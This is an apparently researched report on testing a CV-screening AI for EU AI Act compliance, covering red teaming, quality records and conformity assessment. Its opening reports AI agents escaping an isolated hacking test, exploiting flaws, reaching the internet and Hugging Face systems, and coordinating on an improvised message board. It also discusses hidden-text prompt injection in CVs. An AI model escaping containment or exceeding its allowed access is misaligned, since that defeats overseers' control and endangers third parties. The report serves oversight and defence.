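OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents broke out of a hacking test that was supposed to be isolated. They exploited unknown flaws in an internal service that supplied them with software, then reached the internet and parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

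Impossible tasks contributed to this. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test. These unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on a message board they had improvised. Staff also missed chances to intervene. According to OpenAI's technical report, in late May an internal team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet. A security alert on 27 June led responders to the test, but on-call staff advised them that they didn't need to stop it. The break-in at Hugging Face happened two weeks later. OpenAI had monitors that read models' reasoning but wasn't running them on these tests. It estimates that its current monitoring would have raised the alarm more than a day before the break-in.

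Most of this account comes from OpenAI. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three outside researchers worked at the company for a total of six days.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out rules for organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards against hacking. They are stricter than a hiring tool usually needs, but most have a simple equivalent:

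| What went wrong in 2026 | Rule for the tester | Equivalent for the screening assistant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Test machines had an internet connection that nobody knew about | Allow no connection except to the model, and check this before every test | Send all email to a test mailbox and confirm that none can leave |
| An invented target shared a real company's name | State the permitted targets and actions in every prompt | Use invented employers, and email addresses that the provider owns |
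| Agents kept working on tasks that no model had solved | Confirm that each task has a solution | Let an automated attacker report that it has failed |
| Staff let a test continue after an alert | Monitor the run live and end it if the agent leaves the agreed scope | Let the monitor cut off the attacker without waiting for approval |

Anthropic also wants testers to phrase limits as instructions ("do not use the internet") rather than as statements of fact ("you have no internet access"). If the machine is misconfigured, the statement becomes false and gives the model a reason to misinterpret what it encounters, while the instruction still applies.

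The main danger for this provider is the automated attacker in its own red team, because it is a capable model instructed to break into something. The screening tool is not designed for hacking, and Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. The provider should give the attacker a copy of the tool with invented applicants, and no way to reach the live version.

Isolating a test system can make the test less realistic. A sealed copy with invented employers and a non-working mailbox is safe, but it gives the model more clues that it is in a test. The provider can reduce this problem by making the content realistic while keeping outside connections closed. For example, the CVs can look exactly like real ones while outgoing email is blocked.

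### What the supplier must test and share

The Act explicitly requires adversarial testing from providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, but not from providers of high-risk systems built on those models. Artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* requires the model providers to evaluate their models, including by "conducting and documenting adversarial testing". Systemic risks come from the most capable models and could affect, for example, public health or safety on a large scale. The European Commission's *Recital 114* adds that the evaluation should take place in particular before the model first goes on the market, and that the testers can be internal or independent. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be resilient to attack but doesn't prescribe a method.

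A supplier can therefore meet its duty under Article 55 without testing its model on CVs. It may have spent months testing whether the model helps people build weapons. Those tests are a sensible priority, but they don't show whether hidden text in a CV gets an applicant onto a shortlist. Suppliers of models without systemic risk have no such testing duty.

Punzi and colleagues place final responsibility on the company that builds the high-risk system, but warn that it may lack the technical information to prove compliance. Two articles give it some help. The European Commission's *Article 53* requires suppliers of general-purpose models to give the company enough documentation to understand the model's capabilities and limitations and to meet its own obligations, subject to trade secret protection. The European Commission's *Article 25* requires the supplier and the company to agree in writing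 on the information, technical access and other help the company needs to comply fully.

The 2026 amendment added "AI model" to the list of what the written agreement covers. CERRE, a think tank on regulation, had already interpreted "components" to include models in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026), so the change probably confirms the duty more than it extends it. The article still leaves the details to negotiation, and a small software company has little bargaining power against a large model developer. The EU's AI Office may publish template contract terms, but they would be voluntary.

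Under the amendment, an employer that turns a general-purpose chatbot into a CV-screening tool becomes the provider of a high-risk system. The chatbot's original provider must then supply technical documentation, report known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted access for testing. The original provider is exempt if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its product into a high-risk system. Employers should therefore check the terms before they start, because such a clause would leave them with all the obligations and little help.

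The screening company's contract can start from the same list. It should also require the supplier to disclose how many injection attempts it made, how many succeeded and which safeguards were on. OpenAI found that the instructions and surrounding software of its ChatGPT product could reduce its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure in the hacking test more than a hundredfold. Results for a bare model can therefore greatly overstate the risk of a product with safeguards, while results for a well-protected product can greatly understate the risk of one with weaker safeguards. The contract should also fix the model version, require notice of changes and allow the provider to send thousands of attacks through the supplier's service.

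The provider has to test the rest itself, including text extraction, its own instructions, the cut-off and any tools it has connected. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) includes a principle on documenting prompts alongside data and models. This makes sense because rewording one sentence of the instructions can change how the system responds to an attack.

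Article 53 exempts suppliers of models with a free and open-source licence from the documentation duty unless the model has systemic risk, but Article 25 doesn't exempt general-purpose models from the written agreement. It isn't obvious how a company would get such an agreement from a developer whose model it has downloaded. However, the company can keep the model's version fixed, attack it with full knowledge of its internals and run as many attempts as its computers allow.

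## From test results to quality records

By the time the screening tool is ready for sale, its provider may have run 60 tests across a dozen versions. To show that the version on sale passed the tests that matter, the provider has to link each result to the version tested and the risk it was tested for, and record what it did about the failures.

### One requirement from risk to signature

Suppose the software that extracts text from CVs sometimes reads straight across a page with two columns. An applicant's dates then end up beside the wrong jobs, and the model scores a scrambled career. The provider's file on this risk might look like this:

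| Step | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Risk | Qualified applicants miss the shortlist because of their CV's layout |
| Requirement | The tool shortlists at least 85% of qualified applicants with two-column CVs |
| Acceptance criterion | The whole 95% confidence interval lies above 85% |
| Test plan | 400 qualified applicants from employers absent from the training data, four two-column templates, one run per CV |
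| Version | Tool 2.3, made up of text extractor 5.1, a fixed language model, instruction text 17 and a cut-off of 20 |
| Result | 324 of 400 shortlisted, or 81% (interval 76.9% to 84.5%) |
| Decision | Fail: do not release version 2.3 |
| Corrective action | Fix the column reading, and test every new extractor before using it |
| Repeat test | Tool 2.4 with extractor 5.2: 360 of 400 new applicants, or 90% (interval 86.7% to 92.6%) |
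| Signed record | Reports on both versions, each with a date and the head of testing's signature |

The acceptance criterion allows for chance variation, the repeat test uses applicants the engineers haven't seen, and the report on the failed version stays in the file.

Engineers call such links traceability. A reviewer can follow them from the list of risks to the tests to find any risks that nobody tested, or from the tests back to the requirements to find any results, such as an impressive score on a public benchmark, that have nothing to do with a requirement.

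### What EN 18286 asks of a test

The Act requires every provider of a high-risk system to have a quality management system, a set of documented processes for ensuring and showing that its AI systems meet the requirements. EN 18286, published in 2026, is the European standard for these quality management systems. The final text is on sale, and only the October 2025 draft, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), is free to read. BSI's *BS EN 18286:2026* (2026), a summary by the British standards body, lists verification, validation, suppliers and nonconformities among the subjects of the final version, so those topics were kept from the draft, although the wording may have changed.

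Under the draft, a system's requirements must be complete, unambiguous, consistent with one another, and possible to verify or validate. "The tool treats all CV layouts fairly" would fail, because nobody could say what result would contradict it. Conflicts between requirements are harder to spot. For example, a rule that recruiters must check every unreadable file may conflict with a limit on how many files they have time to read.

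Test plans must suit the intended purpose and the misuse that the provider can foresee. They must include methods and "numerical limits, ranges or other suitable and verifiable measures" for accepting the results. A criterion therefore doesn't need a number if someone can check it, for example that no application disappears when the server restarts. The plans must also set out the test conditions so that others can reproduce the test.

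The provider must complete validation before releasing the system or any modified version, even if the modification is minor. Validation has to take account of the instructions for use. If those instructions tell employers to have recruiters check the files that the tool can't read, the provider has to include those checks in the validation, because they are part of the process it sells.

The draft of EN 18286 contains no pass mark, minimum sample or named attack, so the claim in CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* that the standard "changes everything" seems exaggerated for testing. BSI's *EN 18286 provides a framework for AI quality management* (2026) describes it as a complement to other standards on subjects such as accuracy and cybersecurity. A plan to test ten applicants against a limit of 50% would contain a method and a numerical limit. An auditor could still object that the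 plan doesn't follow best practice, which the draft also calls for, but would have to look elsewhere for that practice.

### Quality as compliance

ISO 9000, which supplies the vocabulary for the general quality standard ISO 9001, defines quality as the degree to which something's inherent characteristics fulfil requirements, according to BSI's *EN 18286 and EU AI Act webinar* (2026). The draft of EN 18286 changes this to a "set of characteristics of an object that fulfils regulatory requirements". A note explains that ISO 9001's concept of quality includes customers' expectations, while the draft's concerns compliance with the Act. Smith's newsletter article *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* says this surprises many people unfamiliar with regulatory quality systems.

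The difference matters because the screening tool's customers are employers, not applicants. If employers are delighted with its speed and never complain about the applicants it misses, their satisfaction would count as evidence of quality under a customer-centred definition but not under EN 18286. The contrast is only partial, because ISO 9001 also expects companies to obey the law.

The draft also drops the word "degree", which makes quality pass or fail. A tool that finds 95% of qualified applicants has no more quality in this sense than one that finds 90%, if both meet the limit. The choice of limit therefore matters a great deal.

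The draft also narrows the word "requirement" to needs that are stated and obligatory, leaving out those that are "generally implied". If nobody writes down that the tool must handle two-column CVs, it can scramble them without failing any specified requirement. Article 15 would still apply, but an auditor who compared test results only with the provider's list of requirements would find nothing wrong.

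Many AI companies already follow ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. Smith reports that the EU's AI Office indicated in May 2024 that the standard wasn't fully aligned with the Act. Companies can select controls from its list, for example, while a standard supporting the Act may not leave such choices to the provider's discretion. BSI adds that Article 17 calls for verification and validation of each AI system, whereas ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for processes. So a supplier's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate doesn't show that anyone tested the model it is selling.

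### Which version passed?

A version number such as "2.4" refers to a combination of parts. The draft requires the provider to be able to link each version to all the written evidence about it and to every company that received it, but only recommends linking it to its components and datasets. For a tool built on a language model, this second link should also be required, because somebody can rewrite the model's instructions or raise the cut-off in a minute, and the old test results may then no longer apply.

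The *Quality management system guideline* (2025) from the Spanish agency AESIA isn't binding, but it calls for providers to keep a version history of the system's software, including libraries and components from third parties. It also calls for a record that each change has passed verification and validation.

Without such links, a summary can look complete when it isn't. Suppose 60 tests cover all the tool's requirements, and the provider reruns 12 of them on version 2.4 after changing the extractor. A table with 60 ticks then mixes 12 results for the version on sale with 48 for the previous one. A test of how the database handles a restart may still be valid, but tests of the tool's scores may not be, because every score depends on the extracted text. The provider should record why it chose not to repeat each of the 48 tests.

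A repeat test can confirm an earlier result without matching it exactly. If version 2.4 really finds 90% of qualified applicants, two tests on separate samples of 400 will often differ by two or three percentage points, and by more than about four only one time in 20. The plan should therefore state how large a difference would count as a contradiction, and record the random settings and the number of runs per CV. If a supplier withdraws the model from its online service, nobody can repeat the test. The saved answers are then the only evidence left, so the provider should keep each applicant's result as well as the total.

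Even specialists get references wrong. The draft of EN 18286 uses the number prEN 18284 for a standard on datasets and, a page later, for one on conformity assessment. AESIA's guide gives the quality management standard the number of the risk management standard. Readers can easily work out what these documents mean, but a similar slip in a test file could link a pass to the wrong version. Having software create the links when the test runs is therefore safer than typing them in afterwards.

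### When a test fails

A nonconformity is a failure to fulfil a requirement. When one occurs, the draft requires the provider to control and correct it, determine its extent and severity, look for its causes, and remove them if necessary so that it doesn't recur. The provider must then review whether the action worked and keep evidence of what it did.

Repairing the column reading corrects the fault in version 2.3 but doesn't explain how the fault got there. Perhaps the supplier released extractor 5.1 and the company installed it without checking it. If so, the corrective action is to require every new extractor to pass a test before anyone installs it. The company also has to find out whether its other products use the same extractor. A tool for sorting internship applications may have the same fault even if it has never failed a test.

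A provider can also turn a failed test into a pass by lowering the limit from 85% to 80%. This is sometimes legitimate, because the original limit may have been based on a mistake, and the draft expects providers to keep reviewing their requirements. The draft also requires someone with the relevant background to approve changes to documents. The file should keep the old limit, the reason for the change and the date, because a limit lowered the day after a failed test deserves closer review.

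After release, a failure also triggers legal duties. The European Commission's *Article 20* requires a provider with reason to think that its system doesn't comply to immediately bring it into compliance, withdraw it, disable it or recall it, and to inform distributors and, where applicable, deployers. If the system also presents a risk in the Act's sense, the provider must investigate the causes and notify the authorities. A provider that finds the column fault before selling version 2.3 can fix it without telling customers. If it finds the fault a month later, it has to tell every employer using the tool, and those employers may need to reconsider people they rejected.

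### Parts and services from suppliers

The provider remains responsible for faults in parts it bought. The draft requires it to set criteria for choosing suppliers, monitor their performance, decide how to check what they deliver and keep records of the checks. This covers software and services, including data labelling, model training and testing. If an outside firm labelled the 400 applicants as qualified, the provider needs evidence about that firm's error rate.

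Controls can apply to the supplier or to what it supplies. A small software company can hardly inspect the offices of a large model developer, but it can test each delivery. A short test is enough to detect frequent faults. If a new extractor scrambles 20% of two-column CVs, a check of 20 such CVs has about a 99% chance of including at least one scrambled file. If it scrambles 1%, the same check has only an 18% chance, and the provider would need about 300 CVs to reach 95%.

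Such checks work only if the provider knows that something has changed. The draft recommends that providers tell suppliers how they will accept deliveries and that they expect suppliers to disclose new vulnerabilities. Both points belong in the written agreement with the supplier, next to the clause on notice of changes.

### The records that the Act requires

The European Commission's *Article 17* lists 13 items that a quality management system must include, from a compliance strategy to the responsibilities of managers. Item (d) covers procedures for examination, testing and validation "before, during and after" development, and how often to carry them out. A small provider may have a simpler quality management system, as long as it is rigorous enough to ensure compliance. Banks and other financial institutions that already follow EU rules on internal governance count as having met most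 of the list, including item (d). They still need to meet the Act's requirements for risk management, monitoring after release and incident reporting.

Article 17 covers the company's procedures, while the European Commission's *Annex IV* lists what the file on each product must contain. For testing, the file must include the procedures used, the main characteristics of the test data, the metrics, the test logs and "all test reports dated and signed by the responsible persons". The word "all" suggests that the report on version 2.3's failed test belongs in the file. But the Act doesn't define when an engineer's experiment becomes a test, so a provider could leave out failed tests by calling them experiments. The provider can prevent this by numbering each test before it starts and explaining any missing numbers.

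Employers get less information, but the European Commission's *Article 13* requires the instructions for use to state the levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity that the provider tested and that employers can expect, and to describe known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect those levels. For the screening tool, an entry might read: "Finds 90% of qualified applicants with two-column CVs (400 tested, four templates). Not tested on handwritten forms." Cybersecurity is harder to describe because the attacker may be a customer, but the provider can say how often hidden text worked without printing the text that worked best.

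The technical documentation includes accuracy for particular groups, but Article 13 requires this information in the instructions for use only "when appropriate". An authority may therefore see a weak result for applicants with foreign degrees that an employer never sees. An employer would be wise to ask for the group results before buying, since its applicants may come mostly from a group the tool works badly for.

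The provider must keep the technical and quality system documentation for ten years after the product goes on the market, according to activeMind.legal's *Article 18*. This is difficult for test sets of real CVs, because data protection law limits how long a company may keep them. The draft of EN 18286 allows providers to destroy or archive old data, as long as destroying it does not prevent compliance. A provider could delete the CVs and keep a digital fingerprint of each file with its score and label. A reviewer could then recalculate the 90%, but could not rerun the test or check whether the labels were right.

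### Arguing from tests to a claim

Even a complete file doesn't explain why the tests, taken together, justify selling the tool. Safety engineers in fields such as aviation and nuclear power do this with an assurance case, a structured argument that links a claim to evidence. A small one for the screening tool could look like this:

- **Claim:** Version 2.4 doesn't put qualified applicants at an unacceptable disadvantage because of their CV's layout.
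- **Argument:** Nearly all applicants use one of three kinds of layout. The tool meets the 85% limit on each, and recruiters check the files it can't read.
- **Evidence:** A count of layouts in 5,000 real applications, three signed test reports and the results of deliberately breaking the text extraction.

Writing out the argument exposes assumptions that test reports leave unstated. The report on version 2.4 shows that the tool handles four two-column templates. The claim holds only if those templates also resemble the CVs people send. If a third of real two-column CVs have a photograph or a sidebar that none of the four templates includes, the 90% is correct but doesn't support the claim.

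An assurance case can also show how doubts add up. If a claim depends on ten points and the provider is 95% sure of each, it can be only about 60% sure that all ten hold, assuming the doubts are independent. That figure is rough because real doubts are often related, but a case built on ten convincing reports can still be fairly weak.

The safety researcher Nancy Leveson criticised the method in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) because people who set out to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is, and to notice less of the evidence against. She proposed that they look for ways the system could be dangerous instead. In the example, an author who already trusts version 2.4 will probably pick familiar templates and may never think of sidebars.

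The best-known example is the Nimrod, a British military aircraft that caught fire in mid-air over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the key dangers. The people involved had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years, so writing the case became a paperwork exercise.

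The Nimrod case shows that a detailed document can reassure people without anyone having looked hard for danger, though it was badly done and so doesn't prove that the method itself is at fault. One remedy is to give someone outside the development team the time and access to run new tests and write the opposing case. For the screening tool, that person would look for qualified applicants whom version 2.4 rejects because of the layout of their applications. The assurance case would then have to address each example.

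### How complete is the documentation in practice?

Providers don't yet have to produce the Act's technical files, and the files won't generally be public, so the available studies look at published documents instead. In *What's documented in AI?* (2024), Liang, Rajani and colleagues analysed 32,111 model cards, the descriptions that accompany models on Hugging Face. Developers filled in the training section most consistently and most often left out the sections on evaluation, limitations and environmental impact. The evaluation and limitations sections matter directly to a company that wants to build a high-risk system on a downloaded model.

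*A trustworthy AI reality-check* (Fehr, Citro and colleagues, 2024) scored the public documentation of 14 AI products for radiology that were already certified for sale in Europe. The products earned between 6% and 61% of the available points, with a median of 29%. Information about training data and limits on use was often missing. A hospital could therefore learn little from public documents before buying, though the companies may well have given their certifiers fuller ones.

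A checklist can at least show what is missing. Buscemi and colleagues built theirs by sorting the Act's obligations under eleven headings. Seven come from the EU's earlier ethics guidelines, and the other four are quality management, risk management, technical documentation and record-keeping. They split these into 48 smaller requirements and attached 66 checks, drawing on standards, an auditors' manual and research papers. They label each check as either a test of behaviour or a "control", which looks at a process or document. They also label it by whether it concerns the data, the model, the processes or the final product. Under Article 15, for example, the check for resistance to attack is red teaming, which they label as a test of the processes and the final product.

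They tried the checklist on a system that the Swedish vehicle maker Scania is developing to detect cyberattacks inside vehicles. Some entries describe work already done, such as simulated attacks. Others are instructions, such as to provide the detection rate, and the table gives no measured rate. The trial therefore shows that the checklist can organise an assessment, but not that it would find a bad system. The numbering is also inconsistent between the two tables. Check M4.4 covers the dataset description in the checklist but the model description in the Scania example, the kind of broken link that a quality system should prevent.

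### Can paperwork replace scrutiny?

Of the 66 checks, 53 are controls and only 13 are tests. Some of those 13 are also weaker than the word "test" suggests. For red teaming, the assessor examines whether somebody carries out adversarial testing, so a token effort could pass. Buscemi and colleagues see controls and tests as complementary and don't claim that their list is complete. Still, a provider could work through the list and keep excellent records even if its tests were mediocre.

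The draft of EN 18286 has a similar weakness. It requires competent staff, but its clauses on verification and validation don't require the testers to be independent of the developers. The same person could set the limit, run the test and sign the report. That may be unavoidable in a company of five people, but a larger company can divide these tasks.

Tests need to be recorded so that outsiders can question them, and cutting paperwork would make that harder. But it is dangerous to treat the existence of a record as evidence that the test was good. A reviewer with limited time should therefore spend some of it rerunning tests instead of checking that every form is signed.

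Rerunning even a few tests can expose false reports. Suppose six of the provider's 60 test reports are wrong, and a rerun would expose any of them. A reviewer who picks ten reports at random has a 68% chance of including at least one of the six. If only one report is wrong, the chance is 17%, so the reviewer should start with the tests whose failure would do applicants the most harm. For the two-column test, that means getting 400 CVs the provider has never seen, running them through the version on sale and comparing the result with the signed 90%.

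## Who checks the evidence, and against which standards

Nobody outside the software company has to rerun that test before the screening tool goes on sale. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, contains the current rules on conformity assessment. Article 43 provides two routes. The provider either checks its own work, which is called internal control, or has it checked by a notified body, an independent organisation designated by an EU country.

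### Internal control

Systems in seven of the eight areas in Annex III, including employment, go through internal control. Annex VI lists what the provider has to do:

- verify that its quality management system meets Article 17
- examine its technical documentation to assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements
- verify that the design process and the monitoring after release match that documentation

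None of these steps requires a new test. The head of testing who signed the 90% result for two-column CVs could also confirm that the file is in order. The provider then signs an EU declaration of conformity, adds the CE marking and registers the system in an EU database.

National market surveillance authorities, which police products already on sale, can still examine the tool later. They can demand the documentation and datasets and, under stricter conditions, the source code. A provider that has broken its obligations risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover. But an authority has to choose this tool from among many, most likely after a complaint, and rejected applicants seldom know that their score was wrong.

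### When a system needs a notified body

Biometric systems are the exception in Annex III. Suppose a company sells face recognition that helps stadiums spot banned fans. It may choose internal control only if it has fully applied harmonised standards, or equivalent rules from the Commission, that cover the Act's requirements. Otherwise, a notified body must assess the system. The Commission has so far cited a standard only for quality management, so a biometric system assessed today would need a notified body. The provider can usually choose any notified body, but if police, immigration or asylum authorities will use the system, a market surveillance authority takes that role.

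AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, follows the procedure in that product's own law, and the assessor checks the AI Act's requirements at the same time. Some product laws let manufacturers skip assessment by an outside body if they apply all the relevant harmonised standards. When the product contains AI, to do so they must also apply standards or Commission rules that cover all of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026) analyses how this route changes the requirements for assessment bodies and identifies blind spots in the rules.

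Annex VII gives a notified body considerable powers:

| Power | When the body can use it |
| --- | --- |
| Full access to the training, validation and test data | Where relevant, and only as far as its task requires |
| Further evidence or tests from the provider | When it needs them for a proper assessment |
| Tests of its own | When the provider's tests don't satisfy it |
| Access to the trained model and its parameters | On a reasoned request, after all other reasonable means have proved insufficient |

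If the stadium company had tested its system only in daylight, the notified body could ask for results from evening matches. If the body still had doubts, it would have to run suitable tests itself. With access to the datasets, it could also check whether photographs of the same person appear in both the training and test data, a leak that a provider's summary would be unlikely to reveal.

Assessors get access to the model only as a last step, which is a problem for security testing. The strongest attacks use full knowledge of the model, so an assessor that can only send queries may overestimate how secure it is. The Act also can't make a provider hand over parameters it doesn't have. If the system contains another company's language model, the provider may be unable to supply them unless its contract with that company covers this.

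### What following a standard proves

Providers don't have to use harmonised standards, but following one gives them a presumption of conformity once the European Commission has cited it in the Official Journal. The Commission explains in its published answers on AI standards that this presumption shifts the burden of proof, so an authority has to show that the system doesn't comply.

The presumption applies only to the requirements that the standard covers. The European Commission says so in its 2025 request for the standards, and each cited standard has an annex that matches its clauses to articles of the Act. EN 18286, for instance, deals with the quality management system under Article 17. If the software company follows it fully, an authority has to presume that the company's procedures are adequate, but not that the tool finds 85% of qualified applicants.

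The provider must also have actually followed the standard, and under internal control the provider itself decides whether it has. Even if there were a standard for accuracy, an authority could rebut the presumption of conformity, for example by testing the tool on 400 new applicants and showing that it found only 70% of them.

### Which standards are ready

The Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for standards in ten areas. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, writes them. The table combines Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a list published in Luxembourg in July, with more recent records:

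| Area | Standard | Status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Quality management | EN 18286 | Adopted 12 July 2026, cited 14 October 2026 |
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | In development in July 2026 |
| Datasets | prEN 18284 | In development in July 2026 |
| Logging, transparency and human oversight | prEN 18229, parts 1 to 3 | In development in July 2026 |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | Draft, open for public comment from May 2026 |
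| Accuracy | prEN 18229-4 | Project begun 4 August 2026 |
| Robustness | prEN 18229-5 | Project begun 4 August 2026 |
| Conformity assessment | prEN 18285 | In development in July 2026 |

The dates for EN 18286 come from Digital Policy Alert, a service that tracks digital regulation. It records that the standard took legal effect through Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274. The dates for the standards on accuracy and robustness come from DIN's project pages. JTC 21 had earlier drafted the two together.

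The two standards that matter most for performance testing are the furthest behind. EN 18286 took about a year to get from public comment to citation. At that pace, the accuracy standard would have to go out for public comment around now, only four months after its project began, to be ready when the requirements start to apply on 2 December 2027. The earlier joint draft may help, but the schedule looks very tight.

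### What providers must argue for themselves

Until standards for accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity are cited, a provider cannot rely on a presumption of conformity with Article 15. If an authority makes a reasoned request, the provider has to demonstrate that its system complies. For the screening tool, it would have to defend its use of sensitivity as a measure, the 85% pass mark, the 400 test applicants, the amount of scanning damage and the effort its attackers made.

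It can still use other documents to support these choices. The ISO/IEC 24029 series describes methods for testing robustness, ETSI's guide covers attacks, and the draft prEN 18282 shows what European experts currently expect on cybersecurity. Luxembourg's list also includes two international projects that may help, ISO/IEC 4213 on measuring classification performance and the ISO/IEC 42119 series on testing AI. Such documents are evidence of the state of the art, but an authority is free to disagree with them.

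A finished accuracy standard would probably leave the pass mark open, because a single figure would not work across sectors. It could still remove some arbitrary choices, for example by specifying whether every provider should use a one-sided confidence bound or a two-sided interval, a choice that decides borderline results. The European Commission's checklist for reviewing standards supports this kind of detail, since it calls for reproducible tests and wording that leaves no room for arbitrary choices.

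### Common specifications and the Cyber Resilience Act

If the standards come too late or prove inadequate, Article 41 allows the Commission to write the technical rules itself, as common specifications. These give the same presumption of conformity. Providers have less freedom to depart from them than from a standard, because a provider that doesn't follow them must justify its own solution as at least equivalent.

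The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, has argued for using common specifications, which it suggests could address safety and fundamental rights concerns that harmonised standards don't capture. It also proposes a benchmarking institute to take up questions that JTC 21 avoids. Such an institute could keep the shared test cases that a minimum score for hiring tools would need.

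In February 2026, the European Commission told the European Ombudsman, who investigates EU institutions, that it wasn't planning common specifications but would reconsider if the finished standards were deficient. It was considering guidance to fill the gaps. Guidance would be quicker to produce but wouldn't give providers a presumption of conformity.

The Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's cybersecurity law for hardware and software products, could help providers meet the security part of Article 15 of the AI Act. Under Article 12 of the Cyber Resilience Act, a high-risk AI system covered by both laws counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements if the product and the manufacturer's processes for handling vulnerabilities meet the Cyber Resilience Act's essential requirements. The declaration of conformity must also show the level of protection that Article 15 requires, so the provider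 still has to deal with attacks specific to AI, such as poisoned training data and hidden text in CVs. Article 12 does not cover accuracy or accidental faults.

The first standard for the Cyber Resilience Act came out on 18 November 2026. It sets generic principles for the whole life of a product, and more than 30 other standards are in preparation, according to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*. A generic standard can improve how the software company handles passwords, updates and reported vulnerabilities, but is unlikely to contain a test for hidden instructions to a language model.

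The law might not apply to the screening tool. It covers cloud services when they support a product's functions, so it may cover a tool that employers install but not one that they use only through a website. The European Commission plans to issue guidelines on how the two laws interact.

### The dispute over who writes the standards

A cited standard can strongly influence what providers test and what authorities accept, although no parliament votes on its text. In July 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman that a few large companies dominated the work on AI standards. The group also objected that the public couldn't find out who the experts worked for or read the committee's minutes and working documents. The Ombudsman opened an inquiry.

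In its reply to the inquiry, the Commission defended a central role for industry, arguing that turning legal requirements into technical ones takes specialist knowledge and that companies are the standards' main users. It also cited a survey, launched in March 2025 by JTC 21's own task group on inclusiveness, in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts.

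The survey is weak evidence. Its results are on a platform that requires a login, and the Commission has no official figures to compare them with. "Independents" could include consultants with corporate clients, which is one reason the complainant wants consultants to disclose whom they represent. Counting experts also doesn't show who has time to write the drafts. The working group responsible for risk management, quality management and conformity assessment has a convenor from Small Business Standards, which represents small companies. That doesn't fit a simple account of control by the largest technology firms.

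Money affects who can help set standards. The EU gives the consumer organisation ANEC an average of €1.37 million a year and the European Trade Union Confederation €366,000 for their work on standards of every kind. The Commission acknowledges that such groups still struggle with the cost and length of the process.

The standards bodies' other defence is consensus, and their attempt to speed up their work has weakened it. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes measures agreed in October 2025, under which a small group of experts already active in the committee would finish six of the most delayed drafts. The drafts would still go to the working groups and out for public comment, but a positive result would let the bodies skip the final vote. Any comments would then have to wait for the next version. If a consumer group noticed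 that a draft missed an important kind of error, providers could be relying on the uncorrected text before anyone fixed it. CEN-CENELEC call these measures exceptional and temporary.

Secrecy seems harder to defend than industry's role. The complainant wanted rules like those for the Commission's expert groups. The Commission replied that the ban on conflicts of interest in those rules would exclude companies that sell AI, and with them much of the expertise. That is a fair objection to the ban, but publishing the names of experts' employers wouldn't exclude anyone. The Commission's case against disclosure was largely commercial. It argued that it had to refuse access to preparatory documents because releasing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN-CENELEC, which sell their standards. It also said that publishing the groups' membership would first require an assessment of the effect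 on CEN-CENELEC's business model.

In 2024, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that there is an overriding public interest in access to harmonised standards that form part of EU law. The Commission interprets the ruling as covering a standard only after it has been cited. By that reasoning, the public has had a right to request EN 18286 since October, even though the standards bodies sell it, but has no such right to the drafts. The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, noted in an April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, that the court hadn't decided whether the public interest extends to minutes and lists of participants.

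Anjinho closed the inquiry on 25 November 2026. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) reports no maladministration. It says that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable and that it reviews the substance of standards before approving them. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published two days later, says that Anjinho wants the Commission to use the means it has to make the standards bodies more open, and has made a series of suggestions. This gives the complainant some support on transparency.

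A new regulation on European standards, which the Commission proposed in October 2026, may do more. According to Adach's *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (2026), it includes new requirements on transparency and inclusiveness, and provisions on common specifications. EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026) adds that it is meant to speed up standards development and give smaller companies more of a say. Parliament and the member states still have to agree on it, so it may come too late for the first AI standards.

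### Self-assessment compared with outside testing

A notified body has less interest in passing a system than a provider that assesses its own system, although the provider chooses and pays the body. The Act forbids notified bodies to design, sell or advise on the systems they assess. Providers must also declare that they haven't made the same application to another body, which makes it harder to look for a lenient one.

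Independence matters most where the tester has to make a judgement. Epic's published results for its first sepsis model differed from those of outside researchers partly because they defined sepsis differently. An outside assessor of the screening tool could similarly question who decided which applicants were qualified. If the assessor only checked the arithmetic in the provider's report, its independence would add little.

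The provider usually has better access than an outside tester. It knows which parts of the system have caused trouble and can run thousands of attacks overnight. An outsider has to learn the system first and may have to negotiate for the data. But developers' familiarity can also be a weakness, because they may share the assumptions that caused a fault.

The time an assessment takes depends largely on whether the assessor collects new data. Labelling the 2,000 applications needed for the administrator test takes 167 hours at five minutes each, or twice as long if two recruiters label every application. An assessor could avoid repeating this work by using one confidential set for every tool of the same type. The assessor would have to limit repeat attempts and reveal little about individual results, or providers would gradually tune their tools to the set.

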